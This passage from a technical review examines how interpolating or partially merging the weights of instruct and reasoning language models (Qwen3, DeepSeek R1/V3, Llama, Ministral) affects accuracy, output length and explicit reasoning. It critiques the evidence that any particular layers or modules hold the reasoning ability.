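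Accuracy and output length both changed slowly at low λ and rose quickly between about 0.6 and 0.7. The team tested that interval in steps of 0.01, with 20 repetitions each. In the 30-billion pair, most of the gain on the 2024 AIME came between λ = 0.60 and 0.63, and most of the gain on the 2025 AIME between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT, substantial improvement began only around 0.69. Some mixes past the rapid rise were more accurate than the thinking parent and produced shorter outputs, including the 4-billion mix at λ = 0.8 and the 30-billion mix at 0.7.

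Lan and colleagues call the jump a phase change and suggest that complex reasoning needs a critical amount of weight change. But behaviour can jump even when a model's internal scores change evenly, as the previous section explained. This simpler explanation also fits the order of the benchmarks, if harder problems require more correct steps in a row.

### Three stages along the line

Taiqiang Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, studied the same Qwen3 pairs with more detailed measurements, in work that later appeared in the ACL 2026 proceedings. They recorded average accuracy, reply length and pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They also counted replies with the marker that closes a thinking model's reasoning block. For the 4-billion pair on the 2025 AIME, they found:

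| λ | Average accuracy | Pass@64 | Average tokens | Replies with the closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (instruct) | 46.6% | 76.7% | 15,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 86.7% | 16,794 | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 90.0% | 12,448 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 90.0% | 11,189 | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 90.0% | 12,681 | 100.0% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 93.3% | 17,574 | 99.9% |
| 1 (thinking) | 80.4% | 90.0% | 22,813 | 99.9% |

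The paper divides the line into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, the closing marker almost never appears, but pass@64 rises quickly. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from rare to universal, and average accuracy climbs. Above 0.6, the main change is longer replies, and accuracy improves only slightly. Two other pairs pass through the same stages. The middle stage runs from 0.5 to 0.8 for the 30-billion pair, and from 0.4 to 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

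The pass@64 column is the most direct evidence on the two accounts. By λ = 0.4, the mix solves as many problems at least once as the thinking parent does. From λ = 0.4 to 0.6, pass@64 stays at 90.0% while average accuracy rises by 15 points, so the mix is becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve. This fits the selection account, but the mix at λ = 0.4 is already 40% thinking model. Between λ = 0 and 0.4, pass@64 rises by 13 points, and the thinking model's weights may be adding something the instruct model lacked. However, that rise is only four of the 30 AIME problems, and the instruct model might solve those four with more than 64 attempts.

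The instruct parent already works through mathematics at length without a marked reasoning block, averaging about 15,000 tokens on AIME problems. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues describe output as growing in the first stage, which is true of the other two benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the average rises from 1,174 tokens at λ = 0 to 6,492 at λ = 0.4, and on GPQA Diamond it rises from 570 to 5,634. On AIME, the average is lower at the end of the stage than at the start.

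Counting the closing marker also misses some reasoning. The paper prints one reply from the λ = 0.4 mix that deliberates at length in the thinking parent's style, then emits a marker meant for tool calls in place of the closing marker, so it is counted as having no explicit reasoning. Misplaced markers might also help explain why IFEval accuracy fell from 83.5% to 70.2% at λ = 0.4. If an automatic checker read unclosed deliberation as part of the answer, it would mark the answer as breaking instructions about length or format. The paper attributes the drop to length limits in some of the questions.

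The marker's appearance looks much less sudden on the log-odds scale. On IFEval, the share of replies with the marker was 1.6% at λ = 0.4, 69.9% at 0.5 and 99.6% at 0.6. The corresponding log-odds are about −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5, an almost linear rise. On GPQA Diamond they are about −3.2, 0.7 and 5.8, which is less even but still shows no sign of a break. These figures can be explained without a mechanism that switches on at a critical λ, although they come from whole benchmarks, and the log-odds within a single reply might behave differently.

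The switching point also depends on the question. In the 30-billion-parameter pair at λ = 0.55, the marker appeared in 34.8% of replies on GPQA Diamond and 34.2% on IFEval, but only 1.5% on AIME. At λ = 0.6, the shares were 90.1%, 74.3% and 48.1%. This pair has no single ratio at which it starts to reason, and the same may be true of other pairs with a reported threshold, such as the DeepSeek mix (λ = 0.504) discussed in the next section.

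The paper's main example is the 4-billion-weight mix at λ = 0.8. It matched the thinking parent on AIME (80.5% against 80.4%) with 23% fewer tokens. It scored 86.9% against 86.6% on IFEval with 26% fewer tokens, and 66.2% against 65.8% on GPQA Diamond with 8% fewer. The token savings are useful, but the accuracy gains are too small to show that mixing made the model reason better. At 30 billion weights, the 0.8 mix scored slightly below the thinking parent on AIME (83.9% against 85.0%), and the 0.9 mix scored slightly above it (86.0%).

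The paper also reports that plain interpolation beats task arithmetic, TIES and other more elaborate methods. *The Thinking Spectrum* found similar trade-offs across methods, but it compared them differently. Lan and colleagues varied the strength of every method, whereas Taiqiang Wu and colleagues tested interpolation at several ratios and the other methods at settings taken from earlier work, which gave interpolation more chances to do well.

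A disagreement about the shape of the accuracy curve is harder to explain. For the 30-billion pair on the 2025 AIME, Lan and colleagues place most of the gain between λ = 0.61 and 0.65. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues report 62.0% at λ = 0, 68.6% at 0.4, 75.3% at 0.6 and 83.9% at 0.8, so more than half of the total gain came before 0.61. The models and the problems are the same, but different token limits or rules for extracting answers could explain the discrepancy. For example, if the scoring program needs a closed reasoning block to find the answer, measured accuracy would jump when the marker appears. For now, there is better evidence for an abrupt switch in format than for an abrupt gain in ability.

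### Mixing only some layers or modules

To see which weights matter, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues took the 4-billion mix at λ = 0.8 and applied it to only some of the 36 layers, leaving the others as they were in the instruct model. These are the results on the 2025 AIME:

| Mixed layers | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Replies with the closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct) | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0.0% |
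| First third | 42.5% | 32,151 | 0.0% |
| Middle third | 54.7% | 20,679 | 10.6% |
| Last third | 51.4% | 14,987 | 31.2% |
| First and middle thirds | 59.1% | 18,044 | 48.1% |
| Middle and last thirds | 69.5% | 13,159 | 100.0% |
| All | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% |

The paper concludes that the middle and later layers store most of the thinking model's reasoning patterns. Mixing only those layers is enough to make every reply open and close a reasoning block. Mixing the first third as well raises accuracy by another 11 points, even though mixing the first third alone makes the model worse. The layers evidently depend on one another, so the score from mixing one group alone does not measure how much of the skill that group holds.

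The researchers also mixed only the attention modules or only the feed-forward modules, keeping the other kind at its instruct values. Attention modules move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward modules process each position separately. When only the attention modules were mixed, the share of replies containing the closing marker fell from 99.95% to 0.68%. When only the feed-forward modules were mixed, the marker remained in 99.9% of replies, but accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. The researchers infer that feed-forward modules make the model think in steps and attention modules supply the knowledge to do it correctly.

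A simpler explanation is that each version contains less of the thinking model. Mixing every module at λ = 0.6 gives 71.0% accuracy and a marker in every reply, about the same as leaving attention out at 0.8. Mixing every module at 0.4 makes the marker nearly disappear, much like leaving the feed-forward weights out. If the feed-forward weights contribute more to the log-odds of producing the marker, omitting them could push the model below its switching point even if they don't store a separate skill. A fair comparison would raise λ in the remaining modules until the total amount of the thinking model matched.

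Mixing only the feed-forward modules makes the model reason explicitly nearly every time but gives it only about three quarters of the accuracy gain. Making the model open and close a reasoning block is therefore not enough to give it the thinking model's full accuracy. The remaining quarter is still consistent with the selection account, since attention may help choose which inherited computations to use.

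### Mixing two styles of reasoning

Mixing an instruct model with a thinking model changes both whether the model reasons explicitly and how it reasons. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating how it reasons, because they mix two thinking models. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 billion weights, one on multiple-choice questions and the other on questions with free-form answers. The multiple-choice model gave concise, structured replies and tended to consider several approaches early. The free-form model tended to follow one line of reasoning and keep checking it, and wrote "wait" 8.76 times per reply, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice model.

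The researchers mixed the two models at varying ratios and used a language model to sort the replies by style. On MATH-500, the share of replies that worked bottom-up, from details to general conclusions, fell steadily from nearly 85% at the multiple-choice end to about 15% at the free-form end. Styles on GPQA Diamond changed only moderately. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, several styles overtook their opposites near the halfway point.

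A crossover doesn't imply a jump, since a share that falls evenly from 85% to 15% also passes 50% in the middle. The experiment adds an example of reasoning behaviour that changes gradually along the line between two models, without the near-total switch seen in the closing marker. However, the parents share a starting point that could already reason at length, and they differ by one short round of reinforcement learning. The results therefore show that changing the weights can adjust the balance between existing styles, but they don't test whether a mix can acquire reasoning ability that one parent lacks.

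### Does a mix resemble an earlier checkpoint?

Lan and colleagues propose that mixing approximates sampling intermediate checkpoints on a training path from the instruct model to the thinking model, which would explain all of their main findings. If so, harder benchmarks improve at higher λ because models also learn to solve easier problems first during training. Mixes can beat the thinking parent because its training would have continued past the point where these benchmarks stopped improving, and adding some of the instruct model would undo part of that extra training. The mixes would avoid collapse because all checkpoints from a stable training run work.

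If a mix of the instruct and thinking models could substitute for a checkpoint from training between them, researchers could use the two published models to study how reasoning develops during training, even when the developer keeps the intermediate weights private.

Training records offer some evidence that raising λ resembles training. *Kimi k1.5* documents a reinforcement-learning run in which accuracy and reply length rose together over about 150 iterations, with length growing faster on harder benchmarks. Raising λ above 0.6 also makes replies longer and, up to a point, more accurate. Below 0.6 the resemblance is weaker. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, AIME replies shrank from 15,097 tokens to 11,189 between λ = 0 and 0.5, while accuracy rose by 16 points. The comparison is not decisive, because the Kimi run used a different model that already wrote long reasoning.

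For these pairs, the weights themselves give a stronger reason for doubt. In a footnote, Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' developers did not actually follow the path they describe. Suppose that the instruct and thinking models were both trained from a common ancestor θ₀, with weight changes Δ_instruct and Δ_thinking. A mix is then

θ(λ) = θ₀ + (1 − λ)Δ_instruct + λΔ_thinking

Even if the thinking model's training followed a perfectly straight path, a checkpoint partway along it would be

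θ₀ + tΔ_thinking

where t is the fraction of the path completed. At t = λ, the two differ by (1 − λ)Δ_instruct. A mix with λ = 0.6 therefore contains 40% of the instruct model's separate training, which no checkpoint from the thinking model's own run would contain.

Mixing a thinking model with its own parent removes the extra term, so the hypothesis then depends on how straight the training path was. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) belongs to a line of work that models the path of the weights during reinforcement learning as low-rank, or close to a few directions. Such a path can still bend, and training in several stages gives it more chances to do so. The DeepSeek-distilled models learned by imitation, so evidence about reinforcement learning may not apply to them.

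So far, the hypothesis is an analogy that fits some of the results. Lan and colleagues did not test it on real checkpoints, and neither Wu team compared its mixes with any. Anyone who has saved weights throughout a training run could test it fairly easily. They would mix the first and last checkpoints, pair each mix with the saved checkpoint closest to it in accuracy, and compare which problems each solves, how long the replies are and how often the markers are wrong. Similar average accuracy would not be enough, because two models can reach the same score by solving different problems.

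### Starting from the true base model

Most of the evidence from full sweeps comes from mixing instruct and thinking models that share a base model, and the Qwen3 pair is unusually similar. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter models using a score that is smaller when the weights are more similar. The score is 0.056 between the base and instruct models, 0.064 between the base and thinking models, and 0.027 between the instruct and thinking models. If the score behaves like a distance and training had moved the two models from the base in unrelated directions, they would be about √(0.056² + 0.064²) ≈ 0.085 apart. They are less than a third as far apart as that, which suggests that they share much of their post-training. An ability found in both models may therefore come from that shared post-training, so a sweep between them can't show that it came from the base model.

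The same paper mixes the thinking model with its pre-trained base, but gives results for only one ratio, which appears to be λ = 0.8. On the 2025 AIME, this mix scored 67.7%, compared with 80.5% when the other 20% came from the instruct model. Pass@64 was 93.3% in both cases, and all replies had the closing marker. The paper concludes that training to follow instructions is crucial for reliable reasoning on hard problems.

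Distance could also affect the score, because a 20% step toward the base moves the weights more than twice as far as a 20% step toward the instruct model. Replacing the base with Qwen3-4B, a hybrid that can answer with or without explicit reasoning, raised the score to 81.9%. Distance can't explain that improvement, because the hybrid is about as far from the thinking model as the base is. The improvement doesn't have to come from instruction following, since the hybrid was also trained to reason.

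Han Wu and colleagues come closer to a sweep from a true base model, though they describe their work as mixing quick and slow thinkers. The quick thinkers are Qwen's pre-trained releases, which they tested with worked examples in the prompt. The slow ones are thinking models that DeepSeek trained directly from those releases. For the pair with 14 billion weights, the paper reports enough figures to place four points on the line between the two models. The second row is based on the assumptions that the paper's task arithmetic adds 30% of the weight difference to the base, and that the reported drops in accuracy are relative to the thinking model.

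| λ | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 47.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 81.8% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.2% | 46.7% |
| 1 (thinking) | 89.0% | 50.0% |

With 30% of the weight difference, the mix gets 83% of the total gain on MATH500 but only 36% of the gain on AIME. At 50%, it gets nearly all of both gains. The large early gain on MATH500 suggests selection, meaning that the added weights draw out abilities the model already had. But part of that gain may come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer clearly, which would fit selection without explaining much about where the harder reasoning comes from. Measuring pass@k for the base and each mix would help show whether the base was already capable of that reasoning. If it already solved most of these problems at least once in many attempts, the mixes would mainly be making those successes more frequent.

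## Mixing or replacing only part of the network

Changing λ for a whole model moves every weight at once, so it can't show which weights matter. Partial mixing takes some components from a thinking model and leaves the others at their instruct values. One difficulty is that the effect of a group of layers can depend on what the other layers contain, as it did in the layer tests on the Qwen3 mixes. Later studies divide the network in other ways, and some use an algorithm to choose the division.

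### Mixing the experts of two DeepSeek models

In most transformers, each layer has one feed-forward module, and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller feed-forward modules, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these routed experts in each of 58 layers and uses eight of them per token, along with shared experts that process every token. So only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for any one token.

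Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, mixed two models with this architecture, the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 and the instruct model DeepSeek-V3-0324. DeepSeek developed both from V3, so neither is the other's parent. Their weights come in about 92,000 tensors, or blocks of numbers, and the researchers mixed the tensors one at a time:

W_l = (1 − λ)V_l + λR_l, if l is in S and d_l > δ

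W_l = V_l, otherwise

V_l and R_l are the V3-0324 and R1 versions of tensor l, and λ is R1's share. S is the set of tensors that the researchers choose to mix. The number d_l is the root-mean-square difference between the two versions,

d_l = ‖V_l − R_l‖ / √n_l

where n_l is the number of weights in the tensor. With the threshold δ at zero, every tensor in S that differs at all is mixed in the ratio λ. Raising δ returns the tensors that differ least to their V3-0324 values. The team tried two versions of S, one with every tensor and one with only the routed experts, leaving out the routers.

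R1 puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, and V3-0324 uses neither. To classify a mix, the researchers forced every reply to begin with the opening tag, then counted how many replies contained the closing one. Most replies contained it only when the R1 share was at least 0.504. The threshold was about the same when they mixed only the routed experts. Reply length also rose steeply around an R1 share of 0.5, though less steeply in the experts-only mixes.

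Klagges and colleagues also averaged each mix's scores on the 2024 AIME and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. As R1's share grew, this average tended to rise more gradually than the closing-tag frequency, and no mix was broken. The closing tag is therefore a poor guide to how much of R1's ability a mix has, as it was in the Qwen3 mixes. Because the opening tag was forced, the test measures only whether a model ends a reasoning block it did not start itself. The team reports only one frequency per mix, which could hide a threshold that varies with the kind of question, as it did in one of the Qwen3 pairs.

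### What the Chimera takes from R1

The researchers next fixed λ at 0.5 and raised the threshold δ. At a δ of about 2.5 (apparently in thousandths), most shared experts had reverted to their V3-0324 values. At higher values, the attention tensors also reverted, leaving only the most changed routed experts in the mix. Scores held steady up to a δ of about 3 and then declined, while replies became steadily shorter. The researchers therefore proposed that the routed experts are central to R1's reasoning and that V3-0324's other components can work with them.

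Klagges and colleagues at the German consulting firm TNG tested the idea by building DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which takes all of its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It was released on 27 April 2025, according to its model card. Without any training after the merge, it scored about as well as R1 with about 40% fewer output tokens.

The paper's abstract says that the Chimera inherits "only the routed expert tensors of R1", which sounds like a small part of the model. The published sizes allow a check. Let E be the number of weights in the routed experts and N the number everywhere else, in billions. Every token uses all of N and 8/256 of E, so

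E + N = 671

(8/256)E + N = 37

The solution is E ≈ 654 and N ≈ 17, so about 97.5% of the Chimera's weights come from R1. Of the 37 billion weights active for a given token, about 20 billion, or 55%, come from R1. It is therefore not very surprising that the Chimera reasons about as well as R1.

Replacing the other 2.5% of R1 (its attention, shared experts, routers and embeddings) with V3-0324's versions shortened the output by about two fifths, with little apparent loss of accuracy. These components evidently have a large influence on output length. V3-0324's routers also sent tokens to R1's experts without obvious problems, so the experts probably kept roughly the same roles in both models.

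The evidence that the Chimera stayed accurate is limited. The team tested it on MT-Bench, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, and acknowledges that this set is not comprehensive. TNG later released a successor, R1T2, and describes it on the model card as "both faster and smarter than R1", but the card includes no scores to support this.

V3-0324 is also a doubtful stand-in for a model without reasoning training. Klagges and colleagues describe it as a version of V3 with broader skills in coding, structured output and tool use, but don't discuss whether its training data included reasoning traces. DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3 (2024) describes distilling reasoning from an R1-series model into V3 during post-training. The 17 billion weights that the Chimera takes from V3-0324 may therefore also have had some reasoning training.

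Two other hybrids would test the claim about experts better. One would combine V3-0324's experts with R1's remaining components, and if it reasoned poorly, the experts would look more important. The other would put R1's experts into V3's pre-trained base model. Klagges and colleagues report neither. Their threshold experiment comes closest, but it removed experts and lowered R1's total share at the same time. It also started from λ = 0.5, very close to the switching point, where resetting almost any group of tensors to V3-0324's values might have shortened the replies.

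### Choosing layers by a method from brain mapping

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026), Lee, Yu and colleagues divide the network by depth. Neuroscientists arrange regions of the cortex along a continuous axis, or gradient, by how similar their connection patterns are, and this axis shifts as children grow up. The researchers asked whether reasoning training shifts a similar axis in a language model.

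They fed 87 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark to a base model and to a thinking model derived from it, and recorded activations at 11 points in every layer. They then compared all pairs of points within each model using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when the same tokens form a similar pattern in both sets of activations. They built a network of points from the strongest similarities and defined a random walk on it, in which steps between similar points are more likely. The main axis of this walk gives each point a coordinate, so that points with similar neighbours have similar coordinates.

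After aligning the two models' axes, the team averaged the coordinates within each layer and calculated the layer's displacement:

D_l = |g_l(thinking) − g_l(base)|

Here g_l is the average coordinate of layer l. A large displacement means the layer's activations have changed their relationship to those in the rest of the model. The researchers smoothed D_l over three layers and selected the longest run of consecutive layers above 70% of the maximum. For Llama 8B this rule selected 15 of 32 layers, so they raised the cutoff to 85%, which reduced the selection to eight.

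The experiment covered six families of base, instruct and thinking models from Ministral, Qwen and Llama. In each family, the team copied every weight in the selected layers from the thinking model into the instruct model. On the 87 problems used for selection, accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME and 5.1 on the 2025 AIME. The table gives accuracy on the other 413 MATH-500 problems, with layers numbered from zero.

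| Model | Copied layers | Instruct host | Host with graft | Thinking donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 85.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 89.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

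In the Qwen and Llama families, where the donor thinking model was clearly better than the host, the graft closed only about 10% to 21% of the gap. The Llama graft also left AIME accuracy near zero. Two of the Ministral donors scored below their hosts, so that family's results provide little evidence of how much ability the graft transferred.

### Control spans

To test whether the gain of a few points depended on which layers were grafted, Lee and colleagues moved a window of the same width through each model two layers at a time, making a graft at each position. The selected span beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Grafts that did not overlap the selected span lowered accuracy on average.

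Grafts of the selected span did better partly because they did less damage. They still solved 91.9% of the problems that the host had solved, compared with 82.2% for grafts that did not overlap the span. They also solved 18.1% of the problems that the host had missed, compared with 10.0%, so less damage probably does not explain the whole advantage. Another useful control would be to replace the same layers with weights from a model that had no reasoning training, to measure how much harm replacement does by itself.

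Longer replies don't seem to account for the gains either. The researchers made ungrafted hosts continue by adding "Wait" whenever a host stopped early. On both AIME tests, the grafts still did better in Qwen 14B and all three Ministral models, even in some cases where the forced replies were longer. On the easier MATH problems, forcing the host to continue worked better than the graft in two of the Ministral models.

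Displacement was a poor predictor of how much a layer's weights had changed. Across six changes from base to instruct and six from base to thinking, the median rank correlation between the two was −0.014, or practically zero. Weight change was spread across the layers, without peaks that matched those in displacement. Some mismatch is to be expected because each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a changed weight in layer 5 can alter the activations in layer 15. The effect of a weight change also depends on how strongly the model uses that weight.

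Choosing layers by the size of their weight change worked worse than choosing them with the brain-mapping method, by 7.1 points on average. However, in four of the six models, the weight-change rule picked a span at or next to the first layer, where replacing weights tends to do a lot of harm. A window in the middle of the network is a stronger baseline. In Ministral 14B, this window was identical to the span the brain-mapping method selected. In the other five models, the selected span did better in 13 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 6.8 points across all 15. The brain-mapping method therefore seems to capture something about the layers beyond their depth.

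### How stable is the selected span?

The span that the method selects depends on the problems used. When AIME problems replaced the 87 MATH problems, the new span overlapped the old one in only two of six models for the 2024 problems and in none for 2025. The new spans also made poor grafts. Tested on the same AIME problems used to select them, they beat the average of three random spans in three models for 2024 and in one for 2025. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method works better on problems that the model can mostly solve. That is plausible, but the sets of problems also differ in size and content.

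The selected layers also depend on the reference model and the cutoff. Measuring displacement from the instruct model instead of the base model moved the selected layers in all three Ministral models to the first half of the network, and they no longer overlapped the original span. In Qwen 7B, raising the cutoff from 75% to 80% of the maximum moved the span from layers 12–17 to layers 4–7.

The clearest warning against treating one span of layers as special comes from OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from its supervised reasoning training. The host was the base model itself, which solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 MATH problems. Copying layers 8–14, the span under study, from the final supervised checkpoint raised this to 41.7, but copying layers 22–28 instead raised it to 44.7. Ten of the 13 spans tested improved the host, and layers 8–14 came fourth, so many parts of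 the donor evidently help a little.

Reorganization and performance also changed at different times across the checkpoints. The pattern of displacement in layers 8–14 was almost complete after 12,000 training steps, but the full model still improved from 63 to 85 correct answers out of 120 on the 2024 AIME between then and the end of supervised training. Grafts worked before the pattern was complete, and the last two checkpoints were worse donors on the MATH problems than the two before them. Layers 24–30 were a useful graft at 8,000 steps, giving 42.3 correct answers, but gave only 12.3 at the end of training. The donor's late layers apparently became less compatible with the unchanged layers of the base model as its training went on.

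### Learning a ratio for every module

*GRIP* (So, Wu and Lin, 2026) avoids choosing layers by hand. It mixes the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, using a separate mixing ratio α_k for each module k. There are 74 ratios: 36 for the attention modules, 36 for the feed-forward modules, one for the final normalization and one for the embedding, which also serves as the output layer. All start at 0.8. Training changes only these ratios and leaves the two source models fixed.

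The training method is a variant of GRPO. The current mix writes 16 replies to a mathematics problem, and each receives the reward

r = c(1 − 0.4h)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number h lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when a reply is long compared with the other correct replies to the same problem. To update α_k, the method works out how each weight in module k should change to increase the reward, then multiplies that change by the difference between the thinking and instruct values and adds up the results. Each module can therefore move only along the line between its two versions.

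After 750 steps, the average ratios were approximately:

| Layers | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 0.85–0.90 | 0.75 |
| Middle (9–26) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Late (27–35) | 0.60 | 0.65 |

On average, the early layers stayed closest to the thinking model, and the middle feed-forward modules moved furthest toward the instruct model, but individual layers varied widely.

A module's ratio doesn't necessarily show how important the module is for reasoning. All ratios started at 0.8, so an early module that had hardly any effect on the reward could have kept a high ratio. The reward also favours short replies, so a module may move toward the instruct model, which lowers its ratio, because its thinking weights mostly add length, even if they also help with hard problems.

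So and colleagues also ran a test that is easier to interpret, in which they held one kind of module at a ratio of 0.5 and varied the other from 0 to 1. Varying attention kept average accuracy between 69.0% and 72.2% and lengthened replies by 26%. Varying the feed-forward modules raised accuracy from 61.2% to 78.2% and lengthened replies by 178%. The feed-forward modules had more influence on both in this range, but some of the difference could come from changing more weights. In Llama 8B, for example, the feed-forward module holds about four fifths of each layer's weights, based on the dimensions that Lee and colleagues list.

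The best result in that test came from a ratio of 0.9 for feed-forward and 0.5 for attention. It averaged 78.2% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the finished GRIP model, which has 74 learned ratios. The comparison isn't entirely fair because GRIP was also optimizing for length, but most of the accuracy available from partially mixing this pair seems achievable without fine control over individual layers.

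### The cost in accuracy

GRIP's average of 76.5% was slightly above the thinking model's 76.0%, with 27% fewer tokens. The average hides clear losses on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench and a very small one on GSM8K:

| Benchmark | Thinking model | GRIP |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| MATH500 | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.0% | 51.4% |

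The gain on AIME is two problems out of 30. The losses are about 13 problems out of 500 on MATH500 and eight out of 175 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The AIME gain affects the average most, although it is based on the fewest problems.

The limit on reply length during training may explain some of the losses. GRIP trained only on mathematics and capped replies at 10,240 tokens, whereas the thinking model averages 18,439 tokens on LiveCodeBench. A reply cut off before its answer would receive no reward, so the cap could have discouraged long reasoning in addition to the explicit length penalty.

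The comparison with simpler mixes is also less decisive than it looks because the average mixing ratios differed. In the tests by So and colleagues, the main fixed-ratio baselines used a λ of 0.8, while the learned ratios fell to an average of roughly two thirds. Lowering λ in a uniform mix also shortens replies, so a fairer baseline would use the same average λ as the learned mix. The SLERP baseline had the same average accuracy as GRIP but used 17% more tokens.

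### Two more rules for setting the ratios

Xia sets each layer's ratio without any training or reasoning problems. The method starts from a bound on how far a mix's outputs can depart from a straight line between the outputs of the two models:

error ≤ ½α(1 − α) ‖δ‖² M

Here δ is the weight difference and M is the largest curvature of the model's outputs along the line between the models. Computing curvature for billions of weights would take far too long, so Xia substitutes Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Xia estimates it from the squared gradients on eight sequences of random tokens. Layers where Fisher information times squared weight change is high receive less of the thinking model. In practice these are mostly early layers, so later layers receive more.

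The rule does not follow well from the bound. Under the published formula, the layer with the highest score always gets α = 0.5 and the layer with the lowest gets about 0.73. But α(1 − α) is largest at 0.5, so the layer judged most fragile gets the ratio at which the bound is loosest. The link between Fisher information and curvature also holds only near a minimum of the loss on the data used, and a language model is far from a minimum on random tokens.

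A score computed from random tokens contains no information about where reasoning takes place, but the method may still work for other reasons, such as keeping early layers close to the quick model. With 7-billion-weight Qwen models, Xia's main version scored 90.2% on MATH500, against 84.0% for an earlier layer-wise method. On the 2024 AIME it scored 26.7%, below the earlier method's 33.3%. Xia claims the best result on five of six benchmarks, but the paper's results show it best or tied for best on four.

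In *QA-Merging*, Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems to choose layers. They measured the cosine distance between the hidden states of a thinking model and a terse one at every layer, and found the largest distances in middle-to-late layers. The contrast was modest. In a pair of 1.5-billion-weight models, the eight most divergent layers averaged 0.046, compared with 0.035 for the rest.

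The researchers labelled each of 128 problems with the model that handled it better, preferring the one with shorter replies when both were equally accurate. In the most divergent 30% of layers, they learned a separate mixing ratio for each weight, training the ratios to bring the mixed model's hidden states closer to those of the preferred model for each problem. They averaged the remaining layers and added a linear correction to their outputs. "Query-adaptive" means that the finished model is meant to reason at length only when a problem needs it, although its weights stay the same for every question.

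With the 1.5-billion-weight models, the combined model averaged 44.9% on seven benchmarks, against 44.3% for the thinking parent, and generated 71% fewer tokens. With Qwen3-4B, it generated 48% fewer tokens, but the average fell from 79.3% to 76.4% and accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 80.3% to 67.8%. The 128 problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, which Zhong and colleagues also used for testing. If any problems appeared in both sets, the scores on those benchmarks are too high.

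Adding layers to the learned group, starting with the most divergent, raised accuracy quickly for the first eight layers and only slightly after that. This shows that eight layers are enough for the method to work. To show that these particular eight matter, the team would also need to test eight of the least divergent layers. Hidden states inherit changes from earlier layers, so a large distance at layer 20 may come from changes in much earlier layers.

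### Do the studies agree on a location?

| Study | What it measures | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Klagges and colleagues | Scores after replacing components | Routed experts, at every depth |
| Lee and colleagues | Reorganized activations, then gains from grafts | Mostly middle or late layers, varying by model |
| So and colleagues | Ratios that favour short, correct replies | Early layers stay closest to the thinking model |
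| Xia | Sensitivity to weight changes | Later layers can take more of the thinking model |
| Zhong and colleagues | Distance between hidden states | Middle-to-late layers |

The studies agree most that feed-forward weights have a large role. This is true of the Chimera, whose routed experts are feed-forward modules, and of the GRIP sweeps and the earlier module tests on Qwen3. In all three cases, feed-forward weights also make up most of the network.

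GRIP and the earlier layer tests gave different results about where reasoning happens, though both used the same pair of Qwen3 models. The layer tests pointed to the middle and late layers, but GRIP removed the most thinking-model weight from those layers. Both results can be right, because the middle layers may contain weights that make the model reason at length. A reward for brevity would then remove part of that effect while the rest of the network preserved most of the accuracy. Xia's pattern is the reverse of GRIP's, but it comes from a rule about which layers are safe to change, so it doesn't contradict GRIP about where reasoning happens.

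Even the studies that point to middle or late layers differ on which ones. The spans that Lee and colleagues selected start anywhere from 40% to 74% of the way through the six main models, and the OLMo span starts at 25%. Differences in architecture and training could cause real variation between models. But the selected span also changes with the test problems, the reference model and the cutoff, so there isn't yet good evidence for a common reasoning region.

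### Enough for transfer, or where the ability resides?

If copying part P of a thinking model into a host improves the host's reasoning, then P is enough to transfer some reasoning ability to that host. The claim that the ability resides in P is stronger, and should also imply that the thinking model reasons worse without its version of P.

A component can have one of these two properties without the other when a model has more than one way to do something. Let a model's success be y = max(a, b), where a and b are two separate mechanisms. The host has a = b = 0 and the donor has a = b = 1. Copying a alone raises the host's y from 0 to 1. Resetting a to 0 in the donor leaves y at 1, because b still works. A researcher who tried only copying might conclude that the ability was in a or in b, depending on which they copied first.

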